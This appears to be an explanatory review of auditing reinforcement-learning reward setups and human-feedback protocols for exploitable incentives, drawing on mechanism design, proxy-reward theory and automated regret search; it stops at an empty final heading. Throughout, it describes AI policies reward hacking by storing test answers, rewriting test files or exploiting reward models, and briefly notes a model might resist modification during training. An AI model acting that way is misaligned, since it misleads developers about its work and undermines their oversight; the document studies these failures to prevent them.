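# Auditing reward and feedback setups for exploitable incentives before training

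## What an incentive audit looks for

An incentive audit is a search for ways an AI model could earn reward during training without doing the work its designers intended. Developers run it before training starts, when flaws are still easy to fix. It covers the tasks the model will practise on, the programs and models that grade its attempts, and the rules for how people give judgments and get paid for them. Some of the methods come from economics and game theory, where researchers have long studied how to write rules that self-interested people cannot exploit. Others come from engineers who build training tasks and attack their own graders before training begins.

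### The training loop

AI companies typically train a language model to predict text and then train it further by reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain describe how this works in an article for the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons. It attempts the task, and a grader scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make whatever scored well more likely.

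The model in this loop is usually called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. An environment is a task with its tools, files and grader. In one common kind, the policy edits the code of a software project that has a bug and a set of failing tests, and the grader then reruns the tests.

When a program can check the result, as here, the grader is a verifier. No program can check advice this way, so developers collect people's judgments, often about which of two responses is better, and train a reward model to predict them. They can also have another AI model do the judging. Each of these scorers is a stand-in for what the developers want and misses part of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flawed grader that scores a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same.

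In algorithms such as GRPO, the model makes many attempts at one task, and training favours those that scored better than the rest. If every attempt fails, or every attempt passes, the model learns nothing. Buyers of training tasks therefore want tasks that the model sometimes solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees named a minimum success rate of 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

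### Reward hacking in a small example

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers. The verifier runs the function on three lists and gives a reward of 1 if it sorts all three correctly. A policy can earn this reward by writing a sorting routine, but it can also write a function that returns stored answers for the three test lists or, if it has write access to the test file, change the tests so that they always pass. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the work the designer intended, and each way of doing so is an exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that AI agents often store the answers to automated tests in their code or tamper with the tests themselves.

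Suppose that in 64 attempts, the policy writes a real sorting routine ten times, changes the tests twice, and fails 52 times. Training reinforces all twelve successes equally because the verifier gave them the same reward. On a harder task, the ten honest successes may disappear while the two test changes remain, so the policy learns only to tamper. That task still meets the minimum of one success in 64, so a healthy pass rate is no evidence that a task is sound. One founder described to Barber and Denain a check in which a human annotator solves the task blind. This shows that honest work can succeed, but not whether dishonest work can too.

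*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) objects to the word "hacking". It argues that the model is doing its job well when it finds the behavior that maximizes the reward as written, and that the designers dislike that behavior. A verifier that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish an answer the model derived from one it copied from an answer key. If the paper is right, an audit should look for problems in the reward rule, which anyone can inspect before a policy exists.

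Auditing early can also save money. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, while the start-up Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing on each one. A bad task can therefore waste more money in training than it cost to buy. Bad tasks are not rare, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix during a review that spring, for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

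### The vocabulary of mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the rule-maker wants. Such a rule, called a mechanism, determines outcomes and payoffs based on what participants do or report.

An auction of a single painting illustrates the other terms. A bidder values the painting at 100, and the only rival bids 60. If the winner pays their own bid, the bidder who truthfully bids 100 wins but gains nothing. The best response, meaning the behaviour that earns most given what the others do, is to bid just above 60, which gains almost 40. Regret is the most a participant could gain by switching from its present behaviour to its best alternative, so the regret of truthful bidding here is almost 40. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, the truthful bidder pays 60 and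 gains 40, and no other bid does better. Truthful bidding is optimal whatever the rival bids, so this second auction is strategyproof, meaning that no participant can gain by reporting untruthfully.

An equilibrium is a set of behaviours in which every participant's regret is zero. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out an equilibrium for two models that train together. A solver answers questions, and a checker decides whether each answer is worth inspecting. They assume that the solver gets some extra benefit from persuasive wrong answers, since ordinary training may already have favoured them.

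Suppose the solver earns 1 for any answer that is sound or escapes inspection and loses 1 for a wrong answer that the checker catches. It also gets a bonus of 0.5 for every wrong answer, caught or not. The solver then scores higher on average by cheating if the checker inspects fewer than a quarter of the answers. Suppose also that the checker earns 1 for a catch, loses 0.6 for inspecting a sound answer, and loses another 0.2 for every inspection. The checker then scores higher on average by inspecting if fewer than half of the answers are sound. The only equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its strategy, is for half the answers to be sound and for the checker to inspect a quarter of all answers.

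Suppose the designer raises the solver's penalty from 1 to 3. Under Agarwal and colleagues' formula, the inspection rate falls to one in eight, and the share of sound answers stays at exactly half because it depends only on the checker's payoffs. A designer who read the reward rule without working out how the solver and checker respond to it would probably not have guessed that the harsher penalty reduces checking without increasing honesty.

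### Policies and raters as participants

In mechanism design terms, the reward rule is the mechanism and the policy is a participant. Honest work on the task corresponds to a truthful report, and an exploit is a deviation that earns more reward than honest work. The auditor checks whether any such deviation exists and how much more reward it earns.

In the sorting example, honest attempts passed 10 times in 64, for an average reward of about 0.16. Changing the tests earns a reward of 1 every time, so the gain from switching, or regret, is about 0.84. For a stronger policy that always sorts correctly, honest work also earns 1, so regret falls to zero even though the verifier has the same flaw. Regret therefore depends on the policy's skill as well as the grader's quality. An auditor who wants to assess only the grader can use a cruder test and check whether the verifier accepts any wrong solution.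 A task is called hackable if a particular attacker can find a wrong solution that the verifier accepts.

People are also participants wherever training depends on their judgments. Their mechanism is the feedback protocol, the rules by which developers collect, pay for and combine those judgments. Suppose three raters score a response from 0 to 10 and the developer takes the average. Two of them report 3. The third believes the response deserves a 6, and reporting 6 would bring the average to 4. Reporting 10 would bring it to about 5.3, which is closer to what this rater wants, so the rater has an incentive to exaggerate. People can also exploit the protocol by putting in less effort. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a company can make sure that the contractors who build its tasks are "not just using LLMs" to do the work. A flat fee per task pays contractors the same whether or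 not they do.

| Mechanism design | Training a policy | Collecting human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Reward rule | Feedback protocol |
| Participant | Policy | Rater |
| Truthful report | Honest work on the task | The rater's real opinion |
| Profitable deviation | Exploit | A false or careless report that pays better |

The two kinds of flaw need different repairs, though one can lead to the other, because distorted reports go into the reward model and a policy can later exploit the distortion. Even a strategyproof protocol with perfectly sincere raters would not make a reward model safe. Sincere people still favour an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, as Wang and colleagues note, and a policy can learn to supply those instead of substance.

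### Where the comparison strains

Economic theory applies almost literally to raters, since they have their own opinions and interests, which the protocol has to draw out. It fits policies less closely, most obviously because their possible actions are hard to list. An economist can reason about every possible bid at once because a bid is a number, but a policy with a command line can do anything that a sequence of commands can do. *Institutional Design* concludes that this space is too large for people to patch every hack in it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, considers this an open problem. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cites a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, under which the best contract for an employer who does not know everything an agent might do is to pay the agent a fixed share of the result. The theorem assumes that no available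 action could severely harm the employer, as sabotage would, and the institute does not want to make that assumption about AI. An audit therefore measures only the gain from the best deviation that somebody thought to try, and the largest possible gain may be higher.

Another difficulty is that a bidder wants the painting before the auction opens, whereas the reward itself produces whatever a policy can be said to want. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use "incentivizes" narrowly, to mean that a training signal locally makes a behaviour more probable, without implying that the model thinks about rewards. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) treats reward hacking as an equilibrium that patching cannot remove, and assumes only that a policy behaves as if it maximised some objective. The auditor loses little by this and even has an advantage over the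 economist, who must guess what bidders value, because the auditor can read the payoff rule in the verifier's code. But UK AISI points out that a model that knows it is in training may act to avoid modification, and a payoff table that lists only the reward would omit that motive.

The last strain seems the most serious for prediction. Economic models usually assume that participants play their best response, but training moves a policy in small steps from its current behavior and can reinforce only what the policy happens to try. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to watch reward hacking emerge. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting reinforcement learning to produce hacking was harder than expected. The group suspects that its Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next. A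 large regret therefore shows that an exploit would increase reward, but not that a given policy will find it within a given amount of training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* accordingly treats hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards.

### How the idea reached AI safety

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared rewards to contracts. They started from the economist's ideal of a complete contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly, but nobody can write one. In 2022 the economist Rubi Hudson set up a reading group on mechanism design for AI safety. Hudson (2022), in *Announcing*, wrote that many safety researchers were enthusiastic about mechanism design but few had used it, and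 attributed this to a shortage of people trained in both fields and of problems ready to work on.

*Mechanism Design for AI Safety Reading Group Curriculum* sets out the programme of a group that met weekly for twelve weeks and then monthly. The topics included shutdown, prediction, bargaining and communication between AI systems. None of the weekly sessions covered checking training tasks for exploits, although a later meeting discussed a payment scheme for truthful reports.

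Public funding followed in July 2025, when UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund of over £15 million. On 1 August it posted *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), a call for economists to work on incentives and equilibria in AI alignment. By February 2026 the fund had chosen its first 60 projects. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* highlights one by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on mechanism and information design, part of which concerns rules around AI systems already in use. The economists thus came to the subject mostly through theory and deployment. The practice of testing graders for exploitable flaws developed at the companies that build and buy environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that a robust grader takes "many many iterations".

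### Scale and anticipation

The value of an audit depends on how it scales. The work grows with the number of environments, the number of tools in each one, and the skill of the policy that will train there. Anthropic found in spring 2026 that it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each environment the systems flagged. A method that gives exact answers for a small auction may be of no use at that volume, while an automated attack that uses little compute may cover every environment but miss exploits that take a longer search to find.

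An audit's usefulness depends just as much on how well the exploits it finds match those that policies later learn. An audit may flag a hole that no policy learns to exploit, as EleutherAI's experience suggests can happen, and the developer then spends effort on a repair that changes nothing. Or it may pass an environment in which a stronger policy later learns an exploit that no auditor had tried. The second error is more serious and harder to measure, because it can be detected only after training, and only if someone is still checking for exploits.

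## What theory says can be ruled out in advance

A proof could cover every policy, including ones nobody has imagined, which a search for exploits can't do. Theorists have found that very little can be proved about a reward if the proof must cover every policy. They can prove more when they limit how far training moves the policy, what the policy can affect, or how its reward depends on its results, but those proofs don't cover some of the exploits an auditor cares about.

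### Unhackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with the proxy, which is the reward used in training. A policy's value under either one is the reward it receives on average. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the value under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

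Two kinds of proxy pass easily. A constant proxy gives every policy the same reward, so it cannot favor a worse policy, but it also provides no training signal. An equivalent proxy, such as the true reward multiplied by two, ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other proxy passes when the set of policies includes all stochastic policies.

The sorting task shows why. Suppose the policy can only write a real sorting routine or store the answers to the tests. The policy is then a single number, p, the chance that it writes the real routine. If a real routine is worth 1 and stored answers are worth 0, the true value is p. If the proxy gives u for the routine and v for stored answers, its value is v + p(u − v). When u is larger than v, both values rise with p, and the proxy is equivalent to the true reward. When u is smaller, any increase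 in p raises the true value and lowers the proxy's, so the proxy is hackable. When u equals v, the only remaining case, the proxy is constant.

Larger problems work the same way in more dimensions. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the reward supplies the weights. If two rewards order policies differently, some small change of policy will raise one sum and lower the other. The theorem therefore holds for any set in which a policy can change slightly in any direction and remain in the set. This includes the set of policies that score close to the maximum and the set that almost always choose the same action in a given situation, so the theorem still applies if a developer assumes that training will produce only policies of these kinds.

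For any finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the proof by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line. In the two-option example they do, so allowing only a few values of p still leaves no such proxy.

Adding a third option, failing the task, makes the escape possible. The true reward is 1 for the real routine and 0 for stored answers or failure, while the verifier gives 1 for the real routine or stored answers and 0 for failure. If we consider only the three policies that always do the same thing, the two rewards never rank a pair in opposite orders, so the verifier counts as unhackable even though it gives full reward for stored answers. The verifier becomes hackable once we include a policy that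 writes a real routine half the time and fails the other half. That policy averages 0.5 on both rewards, while the policy that always stores answers gets a true reward of 0 and a verifier reward of 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Policies in training are unreliable in this way, so the escape is of little use to an auditor.

Even when an unhackable proxy exists, a change in the true reward can make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the true rewards for cleaning the rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the true reward for the last room is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more for cleaning the first two rooms than for cleaning only the last, whose true reward is higher than the other two combined.

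Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely to be reached in training, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Almost every reward in use is hackable in this sense, so an auditor cannot use the label to decide which environments to repair first. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimisation.

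*Imperfect World Models* applies the same idea to environments that imitate the real world imperfectly, as a simulated website might. Here calculation can rule out some reversals. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, δ is the largest difference between the simulated and the real probabilities of what happens next, and h is the number of future steps that effectively count. Then one policy cannot earn more total reward than another by over about δ × h² in the simulation and also earn less by over that amount in reality. If δ is 0.001, this limit is 0.1 out of a possible 10 for 10 steps, and 10 out of a possible 100 for 100 steps. The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer, and the developer has to know δ.

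### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that unhackability is too strict a requirement for real rewards. They start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is correlated if higher proxy reward tends to accompany higher true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition ignores small reversals between proxy and true reward and counts only results worse than not training at all.

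Laidlaw and colleagues ran one test in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward was a shorter total commute, and the proxy was average speed, which correlated with the true reward under ordinary driving. When they trained a policy on speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380. It also fell below the base policy's level in four other settings, including a simulator of insulin treatment and a language model trained on a reward model. All five proxies had correlated with the true reward before training, so an auditor who checked only for correlation would have approved them all.

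Correlation does support a weaker guarantee, which depends on how far training moves the policy. If r is the correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures the distance between the two policies. It is the ratio of an action's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the actions the trained policy takes, minus 1.

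If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1, but the lower bound falls to −0.25 when χ² is 4, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. If the trained policy always uses an exploit that the base policy used once in a thousand actions, χ² is 999. With the same r, the proxy would then have to rise by about 19 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. The theorem does not apply if the base policy never used the exploit.

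Laidlaw and colleagues turned the formula into a training method that penalises χ². In the traffic simulator, the method reached a true reward of about −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward itself. That result used the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer normally cannot observe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) instead gives a rule for stopping training before further optimisation of the proxy starts to reduce the true reward. Results like these can help a developer decide how far to train, but they do not show that the reward is safe for unlimited training.

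### Reward models with low test error

Developers often assess a reward model by how well it predicts human judgments held out from its training. But those judgments are of responses from an earlier policy, and reinforcement learning moves the policy toward whichever responses score highest, even if they were rare in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalization gap.

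Suppose a reward model scores every response perfectly except for one type, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the responses in the data. It scores that type at 10 when the right score is 0. The mean squared error is 100 divided by 10,000, or 0.01, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is only 0.1. A random test set of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing none of that type. If the best honest response correctly scores 8, training favours the overrated type, and a policy that learns to produce only that type ends up 8 points worse than the best honest policy. The reward model overrates this policy by 10 points, a hundred times the typical error.

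*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a general limit on this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The error in a policy's estimated value is at most the typical error on the reward model's training data multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where χ² now measures the distance between the policy's responses and that data. In the example the multiplier is exactly 100, so the limit can be reached. A developer can therefore rely on low test error only while the policy's responses stay close to the training data.

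The usual benchmark for reward models, accuracy at ranking pairs of responses, has the same weakness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three sets of experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. An auditor learns more from the responses with the most extreme scores than from a random sample, but the most damaging responses may not exist until someone searches for them or a training run produces them.

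### Causal influence diagrams

An auditor can also check what a policy is able to affect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a pen-and-paper test for this. The auditor draws a causal influence diagram with one node for the policy's decision, one for its reward, and one for every other relevant variable, then draws an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The policy can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward.

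Here, a policy has an incentive to influence a variable if being able to choose its effect on that variable separately from its other effects would change the reward it can expect. Everitt and colleagues proved that there is no such incentive without a causal path from the policy's actions through the variable to the reward, whatever the probabilities and reward values. With such a path, some values would create the incentive, though the actual ones may not.

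Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on, so a path runs from the posts through the opinions to the reward. If emotional users click more predictably, for instance, the system might earn more reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This breaks the path because changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the reward. It works only if the model predicts clicks on each post as if the user had seen no other posts. Otherwise, earlier posts still affect the reward through the predictions.

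In the sorting task, the policy's commands can change its code and, if it has write access, the test file. Both affect the test results, which determine the reward. Making the test file read-only removes the diagram's arrow from the commands to the file, and with it any incentive to change the tests. The policy can still store answers in its code, because they affect the reward through the same path as honest work. The diagram shows which channels lead to the reward, but not whether the policy uses them honestly.

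Hiding the tests works better against stored answers, and the diagrams can help check whether the hiding is complete. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a system to predict applicants' grades without giving it their race. If race affects which school an applicant attended and the system is given the school, its best predictions may still depend on race. Test answers can leak in the same way. If the hidden lists also appear in an error message, the policy can copy them.

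Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not compare the strength of incentives, is hard to apply to causal relationships that change over time, and requires the auditor to know the diagram's arrows in advance. They point out that many arrows follow from the designer's choices. This helps with known permissions and files, but a diagram that misses a write permission will still give false assurance.

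### A distortion index

Wang and Huang try to measure how strongly a reward distorts behaviour. They treat reward hacking as the multi-task agency problem of the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, the tasks are dimensions of quality, such as accuracy or brevity, and the policy divides a limited amount of effort among them.

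Each dimension has a true weight w, which is its value to the designer, and a reward weight r, which is what the reward pays for it. A number λ between 0 and 1 says how far the reward drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to goals it already shares with the designer. The policy acts as if the weight on each dimension were λr + (1 − λ)w. The distortion index is this weight divided by the true one:

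D = λ × r/w + (1 − λ)

A dimension that the reward does not measure has an r of zero, so its index is 1 − λ, the lowest possible.

Wang and Huang suggest estimating r from how the reward model's score responds to small changes in each dimension, and asking experts or users for w. An auditor cannot estimate λ from the reward alone, because that requires comparing a policy's behaviour with and without evaluation. But λ does not affect the order of the indices, so the auditor can work out that order before training.

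In an example with three dimensions, the true weights are equal and λ is 0.5. Output on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 10.46. The policy maximizes total output, weighted by its own weights, when the effort it spends on each dimension is proportional to the square of its weight on that dimension.

| Dimension | True weight | Reward weight | Index | Actual effort | Ideal effort |
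|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.49 |

The total value of the output, the sum of the square roots, is 4.6. It would have been about 5.6 if effort had been divided equally. The index correctly shows dimension 3 as the most neglected and dimension 2 as the most favoured.

Dimension 1 is a counterexample to Wang and Huang's Corollary 1(b), under which a measured dimension with an index above 1 gets more effort than is ideal. Its index is 1.1, but it gets about a third of the ideal effort. Because effort is limited, the large reward on dimension 2 draws effort away from dimension 1, and the corollary doesn't account for this. In this example, a dimension gets too much effort only if its index is above about 1.87, a threshold that depends on the indices of all three dimensions.

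Because of this mistake, an auditor who trusted the corollary might lower the reward weight on dimension 1 from 1.2 to 1, which would reduce the total value slightly, to about 4.55. Lowering the weight on dimension 2 from 5 to 1.2 would raise the total value to about 5.34.

The index tracks the amount of effort only when true weights are equal, so even its ranking can mislead. Suppose one dimension has a true weight of 4 and a reward weight of 4, while another has a true weight of 1 and a reward weight of 2. With λ still at 0.5, the first has an index of 1 and the second 1.5, but the first gets about seven times as much effort.

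A larger difficulty is that someone has to list the dimensions of quality. Wang and Huang's procedure begins by gathering them from experts, earlier research and users, and a dimension that nobody lists gets no index. In the sorting task, "leaves the test file unchanged" is a dimension of quality, but an auditor who has not thought of tampering will not list it.

Wang and Huang argue that tools make this worse, because every pair of tools can interact and each interaction may need its own check. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that can check five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. These figures depend on useful interactions growing with the number of pairs.

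In principle, a single score for the whole attempt could cover every interaction at once. The designer's objective in Wang and Huang's model is itself a single number, so a grader that reproduced it exactly would cause no distortion. Their objection that one score provides only one dimension of feedback, however complex the grader is, therefore seems too strong. The obstacle is building such a grader. The paper leaves experimental tests of its predictions to future work, so the index is best used to rank concerns that an auditor already has.

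### Contracts for unknown actions

Carroll's theorem about paying a worker a fixed share of the result doesn't require a full list of the worker's possible actions. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015), the employer knows only some of those actions and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

Suppose the worker gets a third of the output, and the employer knows of one action that would leave the worker with 400 on average after the cost of effort. The worker will choose another action only if it leaves at least as much, so the worker's pay will average at least 400. The employer keeps two-thirds of the output, which is twice the worker's pay, and so gets at least 800 on average whichever action the worker chooses.

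A pass-or-fail payment gives no such protection. Suppose the known action produces 1,200 at a small cost to the worker, and the employer pays 400 for any output of at least 300, much as a verifier gives every pass the same reward. If the worker discovers an action that produces exactly 300 at no cost, the worker is better off taking it than the known action, and the employer loses 100.

Carroll proved that no other contract gives a better guarantee than the best fixed share, as long as the payment for each output is certain. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that an employer can usually improve the guarantee by choosing at random among fixed-share contracts. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains that fixed shares also give the best guarantee when the employer knows the cost and average result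 of each action but not how the results vary. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the worst-case shortfall in that setting, compared with the optimal contract, grows in proportion to the number of actions, so it could be large for a policy with a command line, which has a great many actions.

The result is even harder to apply to training, because Carroll's employer can observe the real output and pay a share of it. A verifier has access only to test results, and a reward proportional to those results inherits any flaws in the tests. The theorem covers unknown actions, but it assumes away the measurement problem that makes reward hacking possible.

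The theorem excludes severe harm by assuming that output never falls below zero. Carroll also assumes that the worker never has to pay the employer. Suppose the worker can take a gamble that costs nothing and is equally likely to produce 3,000 or lose 10,000. Under the one-third contract, the worker gets either 1,000 or nothing, an average of 500, and so prefers the gamble to the known action. The employer gets either 2,000 or a loss of 10,000, an average loss of 4,000. The guarantee of 800 no longer holds because the worker shares the gains but not the losses.

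A developer could make a policy bear a share of the losses in training too, by giving it negative rewards. If the worker bore a third of the 10,000 loss, they would lose about 1,170 on average by taking the gamble, so the known action would be better. But a grader can penalise only the harm it detects. UK AISI asks instead which mechanism would best balance a lower probability of severe harm against a less useful model.

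## Computing the gain from cheating with automated mechanism design

Carroll's guarantee covers actions the employer has never imagined, but it depends on assumptions that don't hold in training. Automated mechanism design, which uses computers to find and check rules for one setting at a time, offers something more modest. It can calculate how much a participant in a particular setup would gain from each action on a list. The most useful quantity it gives an auditor is regret.

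### Regret as a lower bound

In the earlier auction of a painting, the bidder valued it at 100 and the rival bid 60. Regret was almost 40 in the first-price version, where the winner pays their own bid, and zero in the second-price version, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

If the best bid isn't known, a computer has to search for it. In the first-price auction, trying every multiple of 10 finds a bid of 70, which earns 30, while trying every whole number finds a bid of 61, which earns 39. The search can underestimate the regret but cannot overestimate it, because the bidder could actually make any gain the search finds.

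The same holds for a grader. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.55 and the best known exploit earns 0.95. Regret is at least 0.40, and this lower bound would rise to 0.45 if someone found an exploit that always passes. Unless the gap is due to chance variation in the two averages, the exploit proves that the grader is flawed. Finding no exploit would not prove the grader sound, since a better search might still find one.

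### One constraint for every false report

Mechanism designers traditionally looked for general rules, such as the second-price auction, that work in many settings. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed that a computer should design a mechanism for each setting. The designer lists the participants, the opinions each might hold, how likely each opinion is, and the possible outcomes. The computer then looks for the rule with the best average result among those under which nobody gains by lying.

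A designer can consider only truthful rules without losing any results that other rules could achieve. If people manipulate some existing rule, the designer can add a layer that collects their real opinions and then applies the same manipulation for them. The results stay the same, and nobody has a reason to lie to the new layer. Economists call this the revelation principle.

Suppose two raters each score a response from 0 to 10, and a rule combines the two scores into a final one. The computer has to choose p(k | a, b), the probability of final score k when the raters report a and b. Let u(a, k) be the satisfaction of a rater whose real opinion is a when the final score is k. The first rater has no reason to report a′ instead of a if

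Σₖ p(k | a, b) × u(a, k) ≥ Σₖ p(k | a′, b) × u(a, k)

The left side is the rater's average satisfaction after a truthful report, and the right side is the average after a false one. The program needs one such constraint for every combination of rater, real opinion, false report and report from the other rater. With 11 possible scores, there are 1,331 probabilities to choose and 2,420 constraints to satisfy, which is easy for a computer.

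The number of probabilities and constraints grows exponentially with the number of raters, because the rule must cover every combination of their reports. Three raters need 14,641 probabilities and 39,930 constraints, while ten raters need about 285 billion probabilities. The number of things each rater judges matters just as much. If two raters each score three responses, each rater has 1,331 possible sets of opinions, and the program has about 4.7 billion constraints.

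How hard the problem is also depends on whether the rule may use chance. If it may, the problem is a linear program, and Conitzer and Sandholm showed that for any fixed number of participants a computer can solve it in time that grows only moderately with the lengths of the lists of opinions and outcomes. If the rule must always pick one outcome with certainty, they proved that the problem is NP-complete even for two participants, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Open problem* that many real applications could not accept a random rule, and asks whether the problem without chance becomes easier when participants can pay one another and the payments always sum to zero.

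A developer could write the same kind of program for a grader. Suppose a coding task has visible tests, which the policy can read, and hidden ones. Honest code passes all of them 55% of the time and otherwise fails them all. Code that stores the visible answers passes the visible tests 95% of the time and never passes the hidden ones. If the grader gives a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, the average rewards are 0.55 for honest work and 0.95 for cheating, as in the earlier example. If it instead gives 1 for passing everything and b for passing only the visible tests, honest work is rewarded at least as much as cheating when 0.55 ≥ 0.95b, so b can be at most about 0.58. For a weaker policy whose honest code passes 20% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.21.

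Without the hidden tests, the grader could not distinguish the two kinds of code, and the developer could satisfy the constraint only by giving no reward for a pass. The program also protects only against exploits that somebody has listed, and the list is never complete for a policy with command-line access.

### How RegretNet searches for false bids

Even for small auctions, the linear program soon has too many constraints to solve. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried it on an auction with two bidders and three items, allowing only five possible values per item. Each bidder then has 125 possible sets of values, which makes 15,625 combinations across the two bidders. The program had about 100,000 unknowns and 4 million constraints, and it took 69 hours to solve. Ten values per item would require about 2 billion constraints, and a finer version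 had not finished after more than a week. Under the coarse solution, bidders whose values fell between the five allowed ones could still gain by misreporting them, with an average regret of 0.019.

RegretNet replaces the full list of constraints with a search for the worst violation. It represents the auction as two neural networks. The allocation network takes all the bids and outputs the probability that each bidder wins each item. For each item, these probabilities add up to at most 1. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, and the bidder pays that fraction of the expected value of their winnings, calculated from their own bids. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than the expected value of what they win.

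Training uses 640,000 randomly drawn sets of bidders' values. For each bidder in a set, an inner search holds the other bids fixed and looks for the most profitable false bid. It starts from a false bid, calculates how a small change in each part of the bid would affect the bidder's payoff, moves the bid in the direction that increases the payoff, and repeats this 25 times. The regret estimate is the payoff from the resulting bid minus the payoff from the truthful one.

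The training algorithm then adjusts the networks to reduce a loss. For a single bidder it is

loss = −revenue + λ × regret + (ρ/2) × regret²

The numbers λ and ρ set the size of the penalty, and λ rises as long as the search finds regret. Suppose one adjustment would raise revenue by 0.01 and regret by 0.001. If regret is close to zero, the squared term hardly matters, and the adjustment reduces the loss when λ is 5 but increases it when λ is 20. Early training therefore concentrates on raising revenue, and later training concentrates on removing the regret that the search can find.

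RegretNet took about nine hours on the auction that had taken the linear program 69 hours, and its estimated regret was below 0.001. Even with five bidders and ten items, it took under 13 hours. In a simple case where the best truthful auction is known, RegretNet's auction had revenue of 0.554, compared with 0.550 for the best truthful auction. It could exceed that optimum only because it was not perfectly truthful.

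The inner search for a profitable false bid works only if the gain changes smoothly with the bid. A verifier that only passes or fails a program provides no gradient, so an auditor has to come up with complete exploits and test them. Reward models give finer scores, so learned attackers can exploit them more easily.

### How much regret the searches missed

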